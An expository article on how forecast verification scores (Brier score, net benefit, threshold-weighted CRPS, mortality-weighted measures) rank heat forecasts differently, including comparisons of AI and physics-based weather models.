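The specific test has the better (lower) Brier score, while the sensitive test has the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold. Operating on everyone has a Brier score of 0.80 and operating on no one has 0.20, though operating on everyone is much better for these patients. A model that underestimated the risk also had a better Brier score (0.154) than one that overestimated it (0.171), but its net benefit at the 5% threshold was lower.

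The two tests are equally good at a threshold of 20%, which is the base rate. The sensitive test is better for users with lower thresholds, but the Brier score gives those users only a fifth of its weight. The criticism is therefore correct for this decision. Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide which test doctors should adopt. They say they aren't making a general case against the score, which they have used in the early stages of building models.

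In response, Flores and colleagues keep the averaging but limit it to plausible ratios. Suppose the ratios of interest run from a to b. Let clip(x) be x if it lies within that range, and otherwise the nearer end of the range. With y equal to 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, and with the missing 2 restored, their formula is

average regret = [mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / [2(b − a)].

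For System A and ratios from 5% to 50%, clipping leaves the flagged days at 50% and raises the unflagged days from 0.4% to 5%. Over 10,000 days, the first squared error totals 90.7 and the second totals 49.75. Dividing the difference, 40.95, by 0.9 gives the 45.5 in the earlier table.

Flores and colleagues repeated the medical comparison with a million simulated patients, using ratios from 5% to 20%. The sensitive test now did better, scoring 0.12 against 0.18 for the specific test. The tests and models now ranked in nearly the same order as they did by net benefit at 5%. The main exception was treating everyone, which is sensible at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

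The simulation's Brier scores look wrong. The model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse score (0.17) than the one labelled "underestimating risk" (0.15), although both should rank patients identically. A calibrated model can do worse on a proper score than a version of itself with shifted probabilities only by chance, which is unlikely with a million patients. In the original paper, the calibrated model scored better. The problem doesn't affect the comparison of the two tests, which follows from their hit rates and false alarm rates.

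A second example used real data on breast cancer. Guidelines disagree about whether doctors should offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one model with special attention to the 2% threshold. Its full Brier score was the worst of the four (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others), so a hospital choosing by that score would have rejected it. But it scored best when they counted only ratios from 1.66% to 3%, the range relevant to the hospital's decision.

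The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to average at all. Assel and colleagues prefer to look at net benefit at each plausible threshold. Flores and colleagues argue that average net benefit lacks a clear meaning, because its unit is the net value of a hit, which changes with the threshold. Averaging net benefit gives regret an extra weight of 1/(1 − r), where r is the cost-loss ratio. This weight rises only from 1.05 at a ratio of 5% to 1.25 at 20%, so average net benefit and average regret will usually agree for rare events with low cost-loss ratios.

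Assel and Vickers (2025) have since made the same case against the F1 score in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*. In their cancer example, the most sensitive test had the highest net benefit, but a more specific test had a higher F1 score.

Neither side's preferred measures are common in machine learning. In their survey of conference papers, Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was very common and that fewer than 15% of the papers on yes-or-no predictions used a proper score. Papers at CHIL, a health conference, favoured AUC. The survey covers machine-learning research, so it doesn't show how weather services choose their scores.

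### When the base rate is uncertain

Users may know their costs but not how often the event will happen. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) holds the cost-loss ratio fixed and averages net benefit over a range of base rates. It spreads the weight evenly over the log odds of the base rate, so a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 has about half its weight on each side of one in 1,000.

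The method first adjusts each probability to the new base rate by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. If the base rate rose from 1% to 5%, a flag from System A would mean a risk of 84% instead of 50%.

For a user with a cost-loss ratio of 10%, the average net benefit over base rates from 1% to 10% is 0.023 for A and 0.017 for B. Over base rates from 5% to 20%, it is 0.066 for A and 0.079 for B. A city might therefore choose A for next summer but B when planning for a warmer climate, where base rates would be higher.

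The adjustment assumes that the hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same as the event becomes more common, as does the defence of scores that leave out the base rate. This assumption is uncertain for heat, because a warmer climate also changes the weather on days above and below the threshold.

The same paper applied the approach to predictions of death in hospital. AUC was higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predicted risks were badly miscalibrated for African American patients. At equal base rates, accuracy was lower for them throughout the range. The sample was too small to support conclusions about the full data set, but the example shows that decisions can be worse for a group with a higher AUC.

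### Tiered warnings

Many services issue several levels of warning. Taggart and colleagues designed the FIRM ("fixed risk multicategorical") score for such warnings in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021). The service sets the thresholds between levels, a weight for each threshold, and a risk parameter α between 0 and 1. At each threshold, the penalty is α for a miss and 1 − α for a false alarm, each multiplied by that threshold's weight. With a single threshold and a weight of 1, the score is regret at a cost-loss ratio of 1 − α.

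For example, suppose a service has two levels, "heatwave" and "severe heatwave", with weights of 1 and 2, and sets α at 0.7. The penalties are then:

| Warning issued | No heatwave | Heatwave | Severe heatwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Heatwave | 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Severe heatwave | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by issuing the highest warning level that has more than a 30% chance of being reached. If the chance of at least a heatwave is 80% and the chance of a severe one is 35%, they should issue the severe warning, which has an expected penalty of 0.45, compared with 0.55 for the lower level. Because this rule matches their instructions, forecasters can't improve their expected score by departing from them. An optional setting, the discounting distance, reduces the penalty when the observed value is close to a threshold.

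According to *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024), the Bureau of Meteorology specified equal penalties for misses and false alarms in the district forecasts of Australia's heatwave warning service, so α is 0.5. Equal penalties imply a cost-loss ratio of 50%, as accuracy does. System A would get no credit under them, because its 40 misses and 60 false alarms would give a total penalty of 50, the same as the 100 misses of a service that never warned. With α at 0.9, the total penalty would be 42 for A and 90 for never warning.

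A high threshold can still be sensible for public warnings if false alarms make people stop responding, as Roulston and Smith argued. But a hospital using the same district forecasts for its own planning would need a different α. Taggart and colleagues also give a method for estimating the risk level that an existing service implicitly uses, which the service could compare with the level its users want.

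### When nobody knows the weights

The main practical objection to all these scores is that users rarely know their costs, and a forecasting centre knows even less about them. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, looked for weather decisions already expressed as cost functions and found none, so they had to invent cost functions for frost protection, heat protection and wind power.

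The objection also applies to AUC and accuracy, because both weight users. Someone who chooses a familiar score because the costs are unknown therefore accepts its weights without checking them.

Rough limits on the ratio are often enough. Flores and colleagues suggest asking experts which thresholds would be too low, because acting would do more harm than good, and which would be too high for anyone to accept. A city official who can't name a cost-loss ratio might still accept 20 unnecessary openings of a cooling centre for each heatwave caught, but not 200. With equal weights on ratios from 0.2% upwards, System B has lower average regret only if the range ends below about 2.8%. If everyone agrees that some users have ratios of 10%, they don't need to settle whether the upper limit is 10% or 15%.

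Ehm and colleagues recommend the Murphy diagram when even rough limits are unavailable or different users need different ones. They mention national and international weather centres as a typical case, because many communities use the same forecasts. If the diagram's curves cross, neither system is better for every user, so a centre that can afford only one still has to decide whose needs count more. When forecasters are paid or ranked by their scores, Ehm and colleagues want the organisers to announce the score in advance.

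A narrow range can also leave some forecast errors unpenalized. Flores and colleagues prove that their limited scores are proper but not strictly proper, because clipping treats all probabilities beyond one end of the range as the same. If a centre counted only ratios from 5% to 50%, a forecaster could say 0% on a day with a 4% risk without getting a worse score, but a health service that visits people when the risk is 1% would then make no visits.

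## Weighting by severity, people and deaths

The cost-loss ratio describes what an error costs a user, but most of the scores described so far treat all events as equally harmful. With an event threshold of 35°C, a day at 35.1°C counts as much as a day at 41°C, and heat in a village counts as much as heat in a capital city. Only the scores for tiered warnings distinguish severe events from milder ones.

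Weights can correct this, but some also change what forecasters have an incentive to report. Forecasters know the place, the season and the size of the population before they issue a forecast, but they learn how hot the day became and how many people died only afterwards.

### Weights known in advance

A proper score stays proper when it is weighted, as long as the weights are known in advance, meaning forecasters still do best by stating the probability they believe. If every case in a large city counts fifty times, the expected penalty for each possible forecast there is fifty times as large, so the best forecast stays the same.

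Such weights can still change which forecast scores higher. Suppose two forecasts with equal false alarm rates cover a city of 5 million people and nine towns of 100,000 each, and every place has the same number of extreme days. Forecast X catches 80% of those days in the city and 50% in the towns, while Forecast Y catches 60% and 70%. Y has the higher hit rate if every place counts equally (69% against 53%), but X does if every person counts equally (75% against 62%). A national health ministry might reasonably choose X, although it is worse for all nine towns.

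### Why weighting by the outcome rewards exaggeration

Suppose a weather service wants to stress extremes, so it counts every event ten times in the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the risk is q and states s then expects a penalty of

10q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s².

The expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports s = 10q / (10q + 1 − q), where q is the true risk. For a true risk of 5%, the best report is 0.5/1.45, or 34%. Exaggerating the risk from 5% to 34% cuts the expected penalty by more than a quarter, from 0.454 to 0.328.

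| Believed risk | Best report if events count ten times |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 91% |

A farmer who reads 34% in a weather app would need to know about the weights to convert it back into 5%. Without that knowledge, a farmer with a cost-loss ratio of 10% would pay for protection that isn't worth its price.

The same happens when forecasts give probabilities across a range of temperatures. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the general result, which Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome, forecasters do best by reporting the distribution they believe in, multiplied by that weight and rescaled.

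It is sensible to care more about misses than about false alarms, but that preference should affect the decision to act, not the forecast probability. A service that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm can measure regret at a cost-loss ratio of 1/11 and act whenever the stated risk is above about 9%. The forecaster then has no reason to raise a 5% forecast to 34%.

AUC does not have this problem, because counting every event ten times counts every pair of an event and a non-event ten times and leaves the area unchanged. Weighting each event by its severity does change AUC. For rare events, it favours forecasts that rank days by expected harm instead of by probability, which may be what a user wants.

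### The forecaster's dilemma

In the extreme case, non-events get no weight. The public often judges forecasters this way, because people ask about the forecast only after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues cite the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives a more everyday example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and wants to know whether anyone predicted it.

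If forecasts are scored only when disasters happen, always predicting one is a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, and they demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated cases. Each observation was the sum of a predictable part and noise, and the noise made up two-thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, while a second forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" also knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 standard deviations. The table gives the squared error of their single-value forecasts and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of their full distributions. Lower is better for both.

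| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of observations. Extreme outcomes usually need luck as well as a strong signal, and nobody can forecast the luck. When the observation was 2, the perfect forecast averaged 0.67, an error of 1.33, while the extremist's forecast averaged 3.17, an error of 1.17.

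The effect weakens as the weather becomes more predictable, and in the simulation it disappeared when the noise was small enough. It should therefore distort judgements of forecasts made a week or more ahead much more than judgements of next-day forecasts.

The effect appears even in forecasts made one day ahead, though. In *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*, Shrader, Thies and colleagues (2026) examined such temperature forecasts from the US National Weather Service. On average, the forecasts were too cool on the hottest days and too warm on the coldest. But when Shrader and colleagues grouped the days by forecast temperature instead of observed temperature, the average error was zero. A reader who saw only the first result might tell the forecasters to predict hotter days, which would bias forecasts that were unbiased.

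It is safe to group days by their forecast because a good forecast should be right on average whatever value it takes. For example, we can take all the days with a forecast above 35°C and check how hot they were. We can start from the days that reached 35°C and check their forecasts only if we also consider the false alarms.

### Threshold-weighted scores

There is a way to stress extremes without rewarding exaggeration. It attaches the weights to temperatures on the thermometer's scale, not to the temperature that happens to occur. Take any temperature z as an event threshold. Let P(z) be the forecast probability of exceeding it, and let o(z) be 1 if the observation exceeds it and 0 otherwise. The squared difference is the Brier score for that threshold, and adding up over all thresholds gives the CRPS. The threshold-weighted version is

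threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) [P(z) − o(z)]² dz,

where w(z) is the weight on threshold z. An honest probability gives the best expected Brier score at every threshold, and the weights don't depend on the outcome, so an honest forecast also gives the best expected total.

The simplest weight is 1 above some temperature and 0 below it. Suppose that temperature is 35°C and two forecasts both give a 20% chance of exceeding it. One forecast puts that 20% at 37°C and the other at 40°C.

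| Observed temperature | Brier score at 35°C, either forecast | Threshold-weighted CRPS, milder forecast | Threshold-weighted CRPS, severe forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35°C | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 36°C | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 38°C | 0.64 | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| 41°C | 0.64 | 5.28 | 4.20 |

The Brier score is the same for both forecasts. The threshold-weighted score favours the severe one if the day reaches 38°C or 41°C and penalises its severity if the day stays cooler. An extremist is penalised this way on every ordinary day. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with all the weight on the highest 5% of the scale, the extremist scored 0.575 and the perfect forecaster 0.018.

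However, the long-run distribution scored 0.019, so the weighted score barely separated it from the perfect forecast. Lerch and colleagues also doubt that weighting makes it easier to establish which of two forecasts is better. In one experiment, the observations followed a normal distribution and the rival forecast had heavier tails. When the weighted scores focused far into the tail, tests based on them detected the better forecast much less often than a test based on the ordinary log score, which used all the data. This is expected in theory when one forecast is exactly right, because every observation then helps to identify it. Real forecasts are never exactly right, and one can be better overall because it does well on mild days, yet be worse in heatwaves. A weighted score is therefore still more relevant for someone who cares only about heat, but it needs a lot of data.

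*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) compares the threshold-weighted score with another proper method, which scores only the days that exceeded the limit. This method avoids the dilemma by comparing the observation with the forecast distribution *given* that the limit is exceeded, so it measures only predicted severity. A forecast with a 1% chance of extreme heat gets the same score as one with a 90% chance if both give the same distribution of temperatures above the limit. The method also fails when no ensemble member exceeds the limit, which is common for rare events. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend the threshold-weighted score, or a closely related one, for high-impact weather.

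### Extreme heat in Switzerland

Allen and colleagues tried these scores on MeteoSwiss forecasts for 149 weather stations, using May to September of 2014 to 2020. This gave roughly 150,000 pairs of forecasts and observations at each of three lead times, from one to three days. They compared three kinds of forecast:

- the raw 21-member ensemble, with a simple correction for altitude
- a statistically corrected version, which adjusted the ensemble's average and spread using the previous 45 days
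- a climatological forecast, which used only each station's temperatures over a 45-day window

For forecasts made three days ahead, the ordinary CRPS was 0.92 for the corrected forecasts, 1.07 for the raw ensemble and 2.37 for climatology. Allen and colleagues then used the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several days at once, and weighted it by MeteoSwiss's heat levels. These levels use daily mean temperatures. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row, because the rows have different scales.

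| Heat level over three days | Share of cases | Climatology | Raw ensemble | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No day at 25°C or more | 97.12% | 4.65 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| One or two days at 25°C or more | 2.40% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| All three at 25°C or more, but not all at 27°C | 0.45% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| All three at 27°C or more | 0.04% | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The statistical correction improved the forecasts at every level. This is evidence against the concern that such correction makes forecasts of extremes worse by pulling them towards average weather. The raw ensemble did badly on severe heat because it predicted it too often.

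The last row is odder because climatology scores best. Climatology hardly ever gives much probability to three days at 27°C, and it receives almost no penalty for this on the 99.96% of occasions when the event doesn't happen. The row is also based on little evidence, since the event happened in only about 60 of the 150,000 cases, and many of those must come from the same few heatwaves. Allen and colleagues found that climatology's probabilities covered a much narrower range than the other forecasts' and discriminated less well. A health service deciding when to prepare would probably be worse off if it switched to climatology.

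A proper score that concentrates on severe heat can still favour a forecast that gives little warning, partly because the score is built from Brier scores, which give little weight to users with low cost-loss ratios. How to weight severity and how to weight cost-loss ratios are separate choices, and a service may need to make both. Allen and colleagues also stress that their scores evaluate forecasts and not warnings, which also depend on costs, communication and how people respond.

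### From temperature to deaths

The Swiss study gave every degree above a limit the same weight. Epidemiologists can supply less arbitrary weights, because they have estimated how the risk of death changes with temperature. *Forecast skill assessment of an operational continental heat-cold-health forecasting system* (Quijal-Zamorano, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) covers 147 European regions. Risk there is lowest at the "minimum mortality temperature", between the 78th and 93rd percentiles of local temperature. It rises slowly below that temperature and steeply above it. Most deaths from heat occur within five days of the heat.

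To turn a temperature into deaths, a researcher reads the relative risk (RR) from the local curve. This is the risk of death at that temperature divided by the risk at the minimum. The share of deaths attributable to temperature is then

attributable fraction = 1 − 1/RR.

If the relative risk at a day's temperature is 1.25, 20% of that day's deaths are attributable to the temperature, or about 10 deaths out of 50. The same calculation with a forecast temperature gives a forecast of attributable deaths.

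The curve gets steeper as temperature rises, so a forecast error of the same size matters more on hotter days. In an invented city, the relative risk is 1.05 at 24°C, 1.18 at 28°C and 1.50 at 32°C, which gives attributable fractions of 5%, 15% and 33%. Forecasting 28°C on a day that reaches 32°C underestimates the attributable fraction by 18 percentage points, compared with about 10 for forecasting 24°C on a day that reaches 28°C.

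An unbiased temperature forecast can also underestimate deaths. If the three temperatures are equally likely, the best single forecast is 28°C, which implies that 15% of deaths are attributable to temperature, but the average of the fractions at the three temperatures is 18%. An ensemble avoids this error if the researcher applies the curve to each member before averaging.

On the hot side of the V, scoring deaths is a special case of threshold weighting. Allen and colleagues note that the threshold-weighted CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS computed on transformed temperatures, where the weight at each temperature is the slope of the transformation. If the transformation is the mortality curve, each threshold's weight is the number of extra deaths per degree at that temperature. A weather service could therefore base its weights on deaths, and the score would still be proper.

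In summer, forecasts of deaths lose skill sooner than forecasts of temperature. Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues found that summer forecasts kept a skill score of at least 0.2 for up to 8.3 days ahead for deaths and 9.5 days for temperature. In winter the two limits were almost equal. Uppsala University's *Deaths in heatwaves are predictable* (2025) describes a related study by Emma Holmberg and colleagues, who forecast heat deaths about a week ahead for the summers of 2022 and 2023. Deaths were easiest to forecast near 20°C in western Europe, where small temperature errors hardly change the forecast of deaths. The forecasts also did well in some of the hottest regions, including the Iberian Peninsula in 2022. Holmberg points out that the baseline, the average of previous years, predicted deaths poorly in two such hot summers. It was therefore easy to beat, and the same system might show less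 skill in an ordinary summer.

### Two ECMWF models in the summer of 2024

In *Forecasting European temperature-related mortality in Summer 2024*, Holmberg and Olivetti (2026) used deaths to compare ECMWF's physics-based model, HRES, with its data-driven model, AIFS. They applied published mortality curves for 854 European cities to forecasts from one to ten days ahead, for each day from June to August 2024. For the "true" values, they applied the same curves to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model. They then averaged the results over the cities, weighting each city by its population.

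| | HRES | AIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of temperature errors | slightly larger | slightly smaller at every lead time |
| Typical size of mortality errors, up to five days ahead | about the same | about the same |
| Average mortality error | too low at short lead times, too high at long ones | too low at every lead time |

AIFS's small advantage on temperature disappeared when the errors were converted into deaths. It underestimated most on hot days. Holmberg and Olivetti say this is because developers usually train such models to minimise average error, which favours accuracy near the middle of the temperature range over the extremes.

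The choice of error measure may matter too. In Rome, AIFS had the smaller average absolute error in mortality but the larger bias. Both are possible because the forecast that minimises absolute error is the median, which is lower than the mean when a few very hot outcomes could bring many deaths. A city planning how many hospital beds to prepare on average should care about the bias, but one that wants each day's figure to be as close as possible might still prefer AIFS.

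The mortality errors of HRES rose sharply at a lead time of seven days, then fell again at ten. Errors don't normally shrink as lead time grows, and Holmberg and Olivetti suspect that the sample was too small. They studied one summer and two models, without ensembles, and some days in 2024 were hotter than any used to fit the curves. Some of the underestimation on hot days may also come from the selection effect behind the forecaster's dilemma, which appears whenever an analyst sorts imperfect forecasts by the observed temperature. The study is good evidence that temperature errors and mortality errors can rank models differently, but weaker evidence about which of the two models a health agency should use.

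### What forecast errors did to actual deaths

None of these comparisons shows that bad forecasts cause deaths, because the deaths are calculated from a curve that doesn't depend on the forecast. In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) looked for this effect by combining records of all deaths in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017 with weather data and the National Weather Service's day-ahead temperature forecasts. They compared days with similar weather but different forecast errors, after allowing for differences between places and times.

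Forecasts that were too mild raised mortality, but forecasts that were too extreme did not lower it, which is why more accurate forecasts save lives. If a forecast that was 3°C too hot prevented as many deaths as one that was 3°C too cool caused, the errors would cancel out and better forecasts would not reduce deaths. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine estimated that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year, up from an estimate of 1,700 in their March 2022 draft.

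The newer paper by Shrader, Thies and colleagues, which uses data from 2004 onwards, finds an effect in the same direction. On hot days, forecasts that were too cool were especially deadly, while forecasts that were too warm had no significant effect. The paper also includes a survey of US forecasters, in which the median respondent expected forecast errors to roughly halve by 2100. In today's climate, that improvement would save about 2,000 lives a year, and an accelerated improvement would save about 2,900. With warming of 1.6°C to 3.8°C, halving the errors would save another 600 to 1,900 lives a year on hot days alone. The projections of accuracy are much less secure than the finding about past errors because they come from only 11 forecasters.

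These results don't support overstating the heat on purpose, which a health agency could have argued for if hotter forecasts had reliably reduced deaths on hot days. They do suggest that a score for public heat forecasts should penalise forecasts that are too cool more heavily than those that are too hot, as a low cost-loss ratio does.

The estimates depend on the assumption that forecast errors don't coincide with anything else harmful. If the weather service tended to underestimate temperature on unusually humid days, for example, humidity would have caused some of the deaths attributed to forecast errors. Shrader and colleagues report that the earlier work held up when they controlled for many other weather variables.

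### Uncertain curves, uneven data and public response

Mortality curves are uncertain. In *Heat-related mortality in Europe during the summer of 2022*, Ballester, Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues (2023) estimated 61,672 heat deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 37,643 to 86,807. An error that scaled all the deaths up or down equally would not change how two forecasts rank, but an error in the curve's shape might. In *Developing a Heatwave Early Warning System for Sweden*, Åström, Ebi and colleagues (2014) applied several curves for Stockholm to the same ECMWF forecasts. They found that forecast errors changed the predicted risk by different amounts depending on the curve, and the more complex curves appeared more sensitive. An analyst should therefore repeat the comparison with other plausible curves before deciding which forecast is better. Holmberg and Olivetti did not include this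 uncertainty.

The choice of weights also determines how much each place's forecasts count. In the 2022 estimates, Italy had about 11% of the population and 29% of the heat deaths, so a score weighted by deaths would depend heavily on forecasts for Italy. That is defensible if the aim is to save as many lives as possible. Giving no weight to places without a curve is harder to defend, and curves exist only where someone has kept good records of deaths. The 854 cities leave out the countryside. In the United States, the authorities withhold figures for counties with few deaths, and Shrader and colleagues filled the gaps with statewide rates (leaving those counties out made little difference). Weighting by money adds a bias towards rich districts, where the same flood destroys more dollars' worth of property. Reporting the score for each region alongside the weighted total would at least show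 which regions lose from the choice of weights.

A deeper problem is that nobody can observe the deaths that heat causes. Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues note that health registries have no code for them, so researchers use the same curve to estimate deaths from the forecast and from the observed weather, then score the first estimate against the second. This tests the temperature forecast, weighted by harm, but can't reveal errors in the curve. The alternative is to define the event by recorded deaths. *Evaluation of an Early-Warning System for Heat Wave-Related Mortality in Europe* did this for 1–15 August 2003, defining the event as mortality above an emergency threshold. When given the observed temperatures, its model correctly predicted the event with high confidence across most of Spain, France and northern Italy.

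Recorded deaths also have a drawback, because they depend on how people respond to the forecast. If a city receives a good forecast, opens its shelters and keeps deaths below the emergency threshold, the forecast will count as a false alarm in the two-by-two table and look worse than if nobody had heeded it.

The estimates of lives saved also combine forecast quality with public response. Kristie Ebi, a professor of global health at the University of Washington, told the Press Herald that forecasts don't reach everyone, and mentioned homeless people, tourists and older adults with limited internet access. A more accurate model would do little for them. The response may also change as forecasts improve. In an interview for Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), Thies said the main results assume people will keep reacting as they do now.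 If people come to rely on forecasts, good ones might help them more, but a rare bad one might also hurt them more.

For a government deciding how much to spend on forecasting, a measure that combines the effects of the forecast and the response is the right one, because lives saved depend on both. It is much less useful for choosing between two weather models. Detecting the effect of forecast errors took more than a decade of data on deaths across the United States, and a new model is usually replaced long before it has that much data.

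## How the choice of score changes the ranking of AI weather models on heat

Anyone choosing between two current models has to rely on scores calculated from forecast and observed temperatures. Several research groups have used such scores to compare AI weather models with physics-based ones on extreme heat, and their rankings differ. This is partly because they chose different scores, partly because some compared single forecasts with ensembles, and partly because they treated different temperatures as the truth.

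### A single forecast against an ensemble

Zhao and colleagues compared forecasts of warm days in 2020 using the ROC skill score, which they chose because it doesn't depend on the base rate. They counted a day as a warm extreme if its highest temperature exceeded that year's 90th percentile for the grid cell, so the base rate was about 10%. They checked the AI models against ERA5 and ECMWF's forecasts against ECMWF's own starting conditions. FuXi, in the table below, is an AI model from Fudan University.

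| ROC skill score for warm extremes | 3 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| HRES, ECMWF's single forecast | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| GraphCast | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| FuXi | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Average of the ECMWF ensemble | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the three AI models tend to beat HRES up to three days ahead and fall behind later. On the global average, however, GraphCast and FuXi had already fallen level with HRES by the third day, and Pangu-Weather had fallen behind it. The ranking also varied by region. Over the North Atlantic, GraphCast was still well ahead of HRES at ten days (0.58 against 0.39).

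The ensemble's lead over all the single forecasts is much larger, but part of it comes from the scoring. A single forecast gives one temperature, which Zhao and colleagues turned into a yes or no by comparing it with the event threshold. This gives one point on the ROC curve between the two corners, while an ensemble of 50 members can give 50. Joining the single point to the corners with straight lines leaves out the area that the rest of the curve would have enclosed.

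The next table shows how much the choice of score can matter. It compares three ways of scoring the invented forecast with an AUC of 0.921, which separates events from non-events equally well in each case.

| ROC skill score of the same forecast | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All decision thresholds | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The single best threshold | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| One threshold that gives as many warnings as events | 0.57 | 0.31 |

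An unbiased single weather forecast matches the last row, because it predicts extremes about as often as they occur. The handicap grows as events become rarer, which helps explain why the gap between HRES and the ensemble widened when Zhao and colleagues moved to the 99th percentile. Ranking the days by forecast temperature can remove most of the handicap, as it did for Pangu-Weather's forecasts of heat records.

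Ensembles also have a real advantage. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* compares a single forecast and an ensemble from one AI system by relative economic value, a score in which each user acts at one threshold. For the hottest and coldest 10% of temperatures, the ensemble's peak value was about 0.7 one day ahead, against 0.47 for the single forecast. At ten days it was about 0.27 against 0.05. This comparison isn't quite even either, because the ensemble's users could act at whichever probability was most useful, while the single forecast's users had to act at the event threshold. But the ensemble's lead doesn't come from the area that extra points add under a curve.

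The ensemble's score of 0.86 at ten days is less impressive than it looks, because each grid cell had one threshold for the whole year. Outside the tropics, most of the warmest 10% of days fall in summer, so the date alone can separate them from most other days. If they all fell within one 90-day season, a rule that forecast a warm extreme on every day of that season would score 0.84. That is well above HRES's score at three days, although the rule doesn't identify which summer days will be hot.

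Among the single forecasts, the ranking depends on how extreme the event is. At a lead time of five days, GraphCast and HRES scored equally well at the 80th-percentile threshold, but HRES scored clearly better at the 99th. Zhao and colleagues found that the AI forecasts became smoother at longer lead times. A smoother forecast reaches a high threshold less often, so it misses more events.

Smoothness can help on other scores. For wet extremes ten days ahead, Zhao and colleagues found that FuXi beat HRES on the Brier score, although HRES was ahead on the ROC skill score. For yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier score is the share that were wrong. It counts a false alarm as heavily as a miss, which favours a model that seldom predicts an extreme.

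### Accuracy and hit rate at 10 to 15 days

This effect is stronger in longer-range forecasts. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) compared single forecasts from six AI models and three physics-based ones, 10 to 15 days ahead, for the periods of six large heatwaves from 2021 to 2024. It defined extreme heat as a temperature at least two standard deviations above the 1990–2019 average for that place, date and hour. Such heat covered about 4.8% of the world's land during these periods, roughly twice what a normal distribution would imply.

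The table gives their results for all land at ten days. ArchesWeather is an AI model from the French institute INRIA, and CMA and NCEP are the Chinese and US national forecasting centres. The last column is the relative economic value for a user with a cost-loss ratio of 10%, calculated from the average hit rates and precisions.

| | Accuracy | Hit rate | Precision | Equitable threat score | Value |
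|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeather | 95.8% | 9% | 36% | 0.067 | 0.07 |
| Climatology (never extreme) | 95.2% | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| FuXi | 94.2% | 13% | 28% | 0.080 | 0.09 |
| AIFS | 94.0% | 18% | 28% | 0.105 | 0.13 |
| ECMWF physics model | 93.2% | 23% | 27% | 0.117 | 0.16 |
| CMA physics model | 91.5% | 29% | 25% | 0.122 | 0.19 |
| NCEP physics model | 91.0% | 37% | 27% | 0.147 | 0.25 |

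Ranking these forecasts by accuracy almost exactly reverses their order by hit rate. Averaged over the six lead times, FuXi was about 95% accurate and ArchesWeather about 96%, but both caught fewer than 10% of the extremes at most lead times. ArchesWeather's small lead over climatology comes from the coarser grid on which Decancq and colleagues scored it. Extreme heat covered about 16% less area on that grid, so a forecast of "never" would also have been about 96% accurate.

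FuXi and ArchesWeather were also the only models to beat climatology on root mean square error for temperature, by 8.0% and 5.3% over all land and all six lead times. Their developers trained them to keep average errors small, which favours forecasts close to normal temperatures. ArchesWeather also averages four versions of the model, which smooths its forecasts further. Someone choosing a model by average error would therefore pick one that rarely warns of extreme heat.

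The hit rate has the opposite weakness, because it ignores false alarms. NCEP had the highest hit rate, but it predicted about 40% more extreme heat than occurred. NCEP still came first on the equitable threat score, which penalises false alarms, so its lead didn't come only from issuing more warnings.

NCEP also has the highest value for the user with a ratio of 10%. Its warm bias works like a lower decision threshold, and for this user the extra hits outweigh the extra false alarms. Users of AIFS could get a similar effect by acting when its forecast is, say, 1.5 standard deviations above normal. The table therefore compares the models at very different warning rates, and doesn't show which would be best if users chose a threshold for each.

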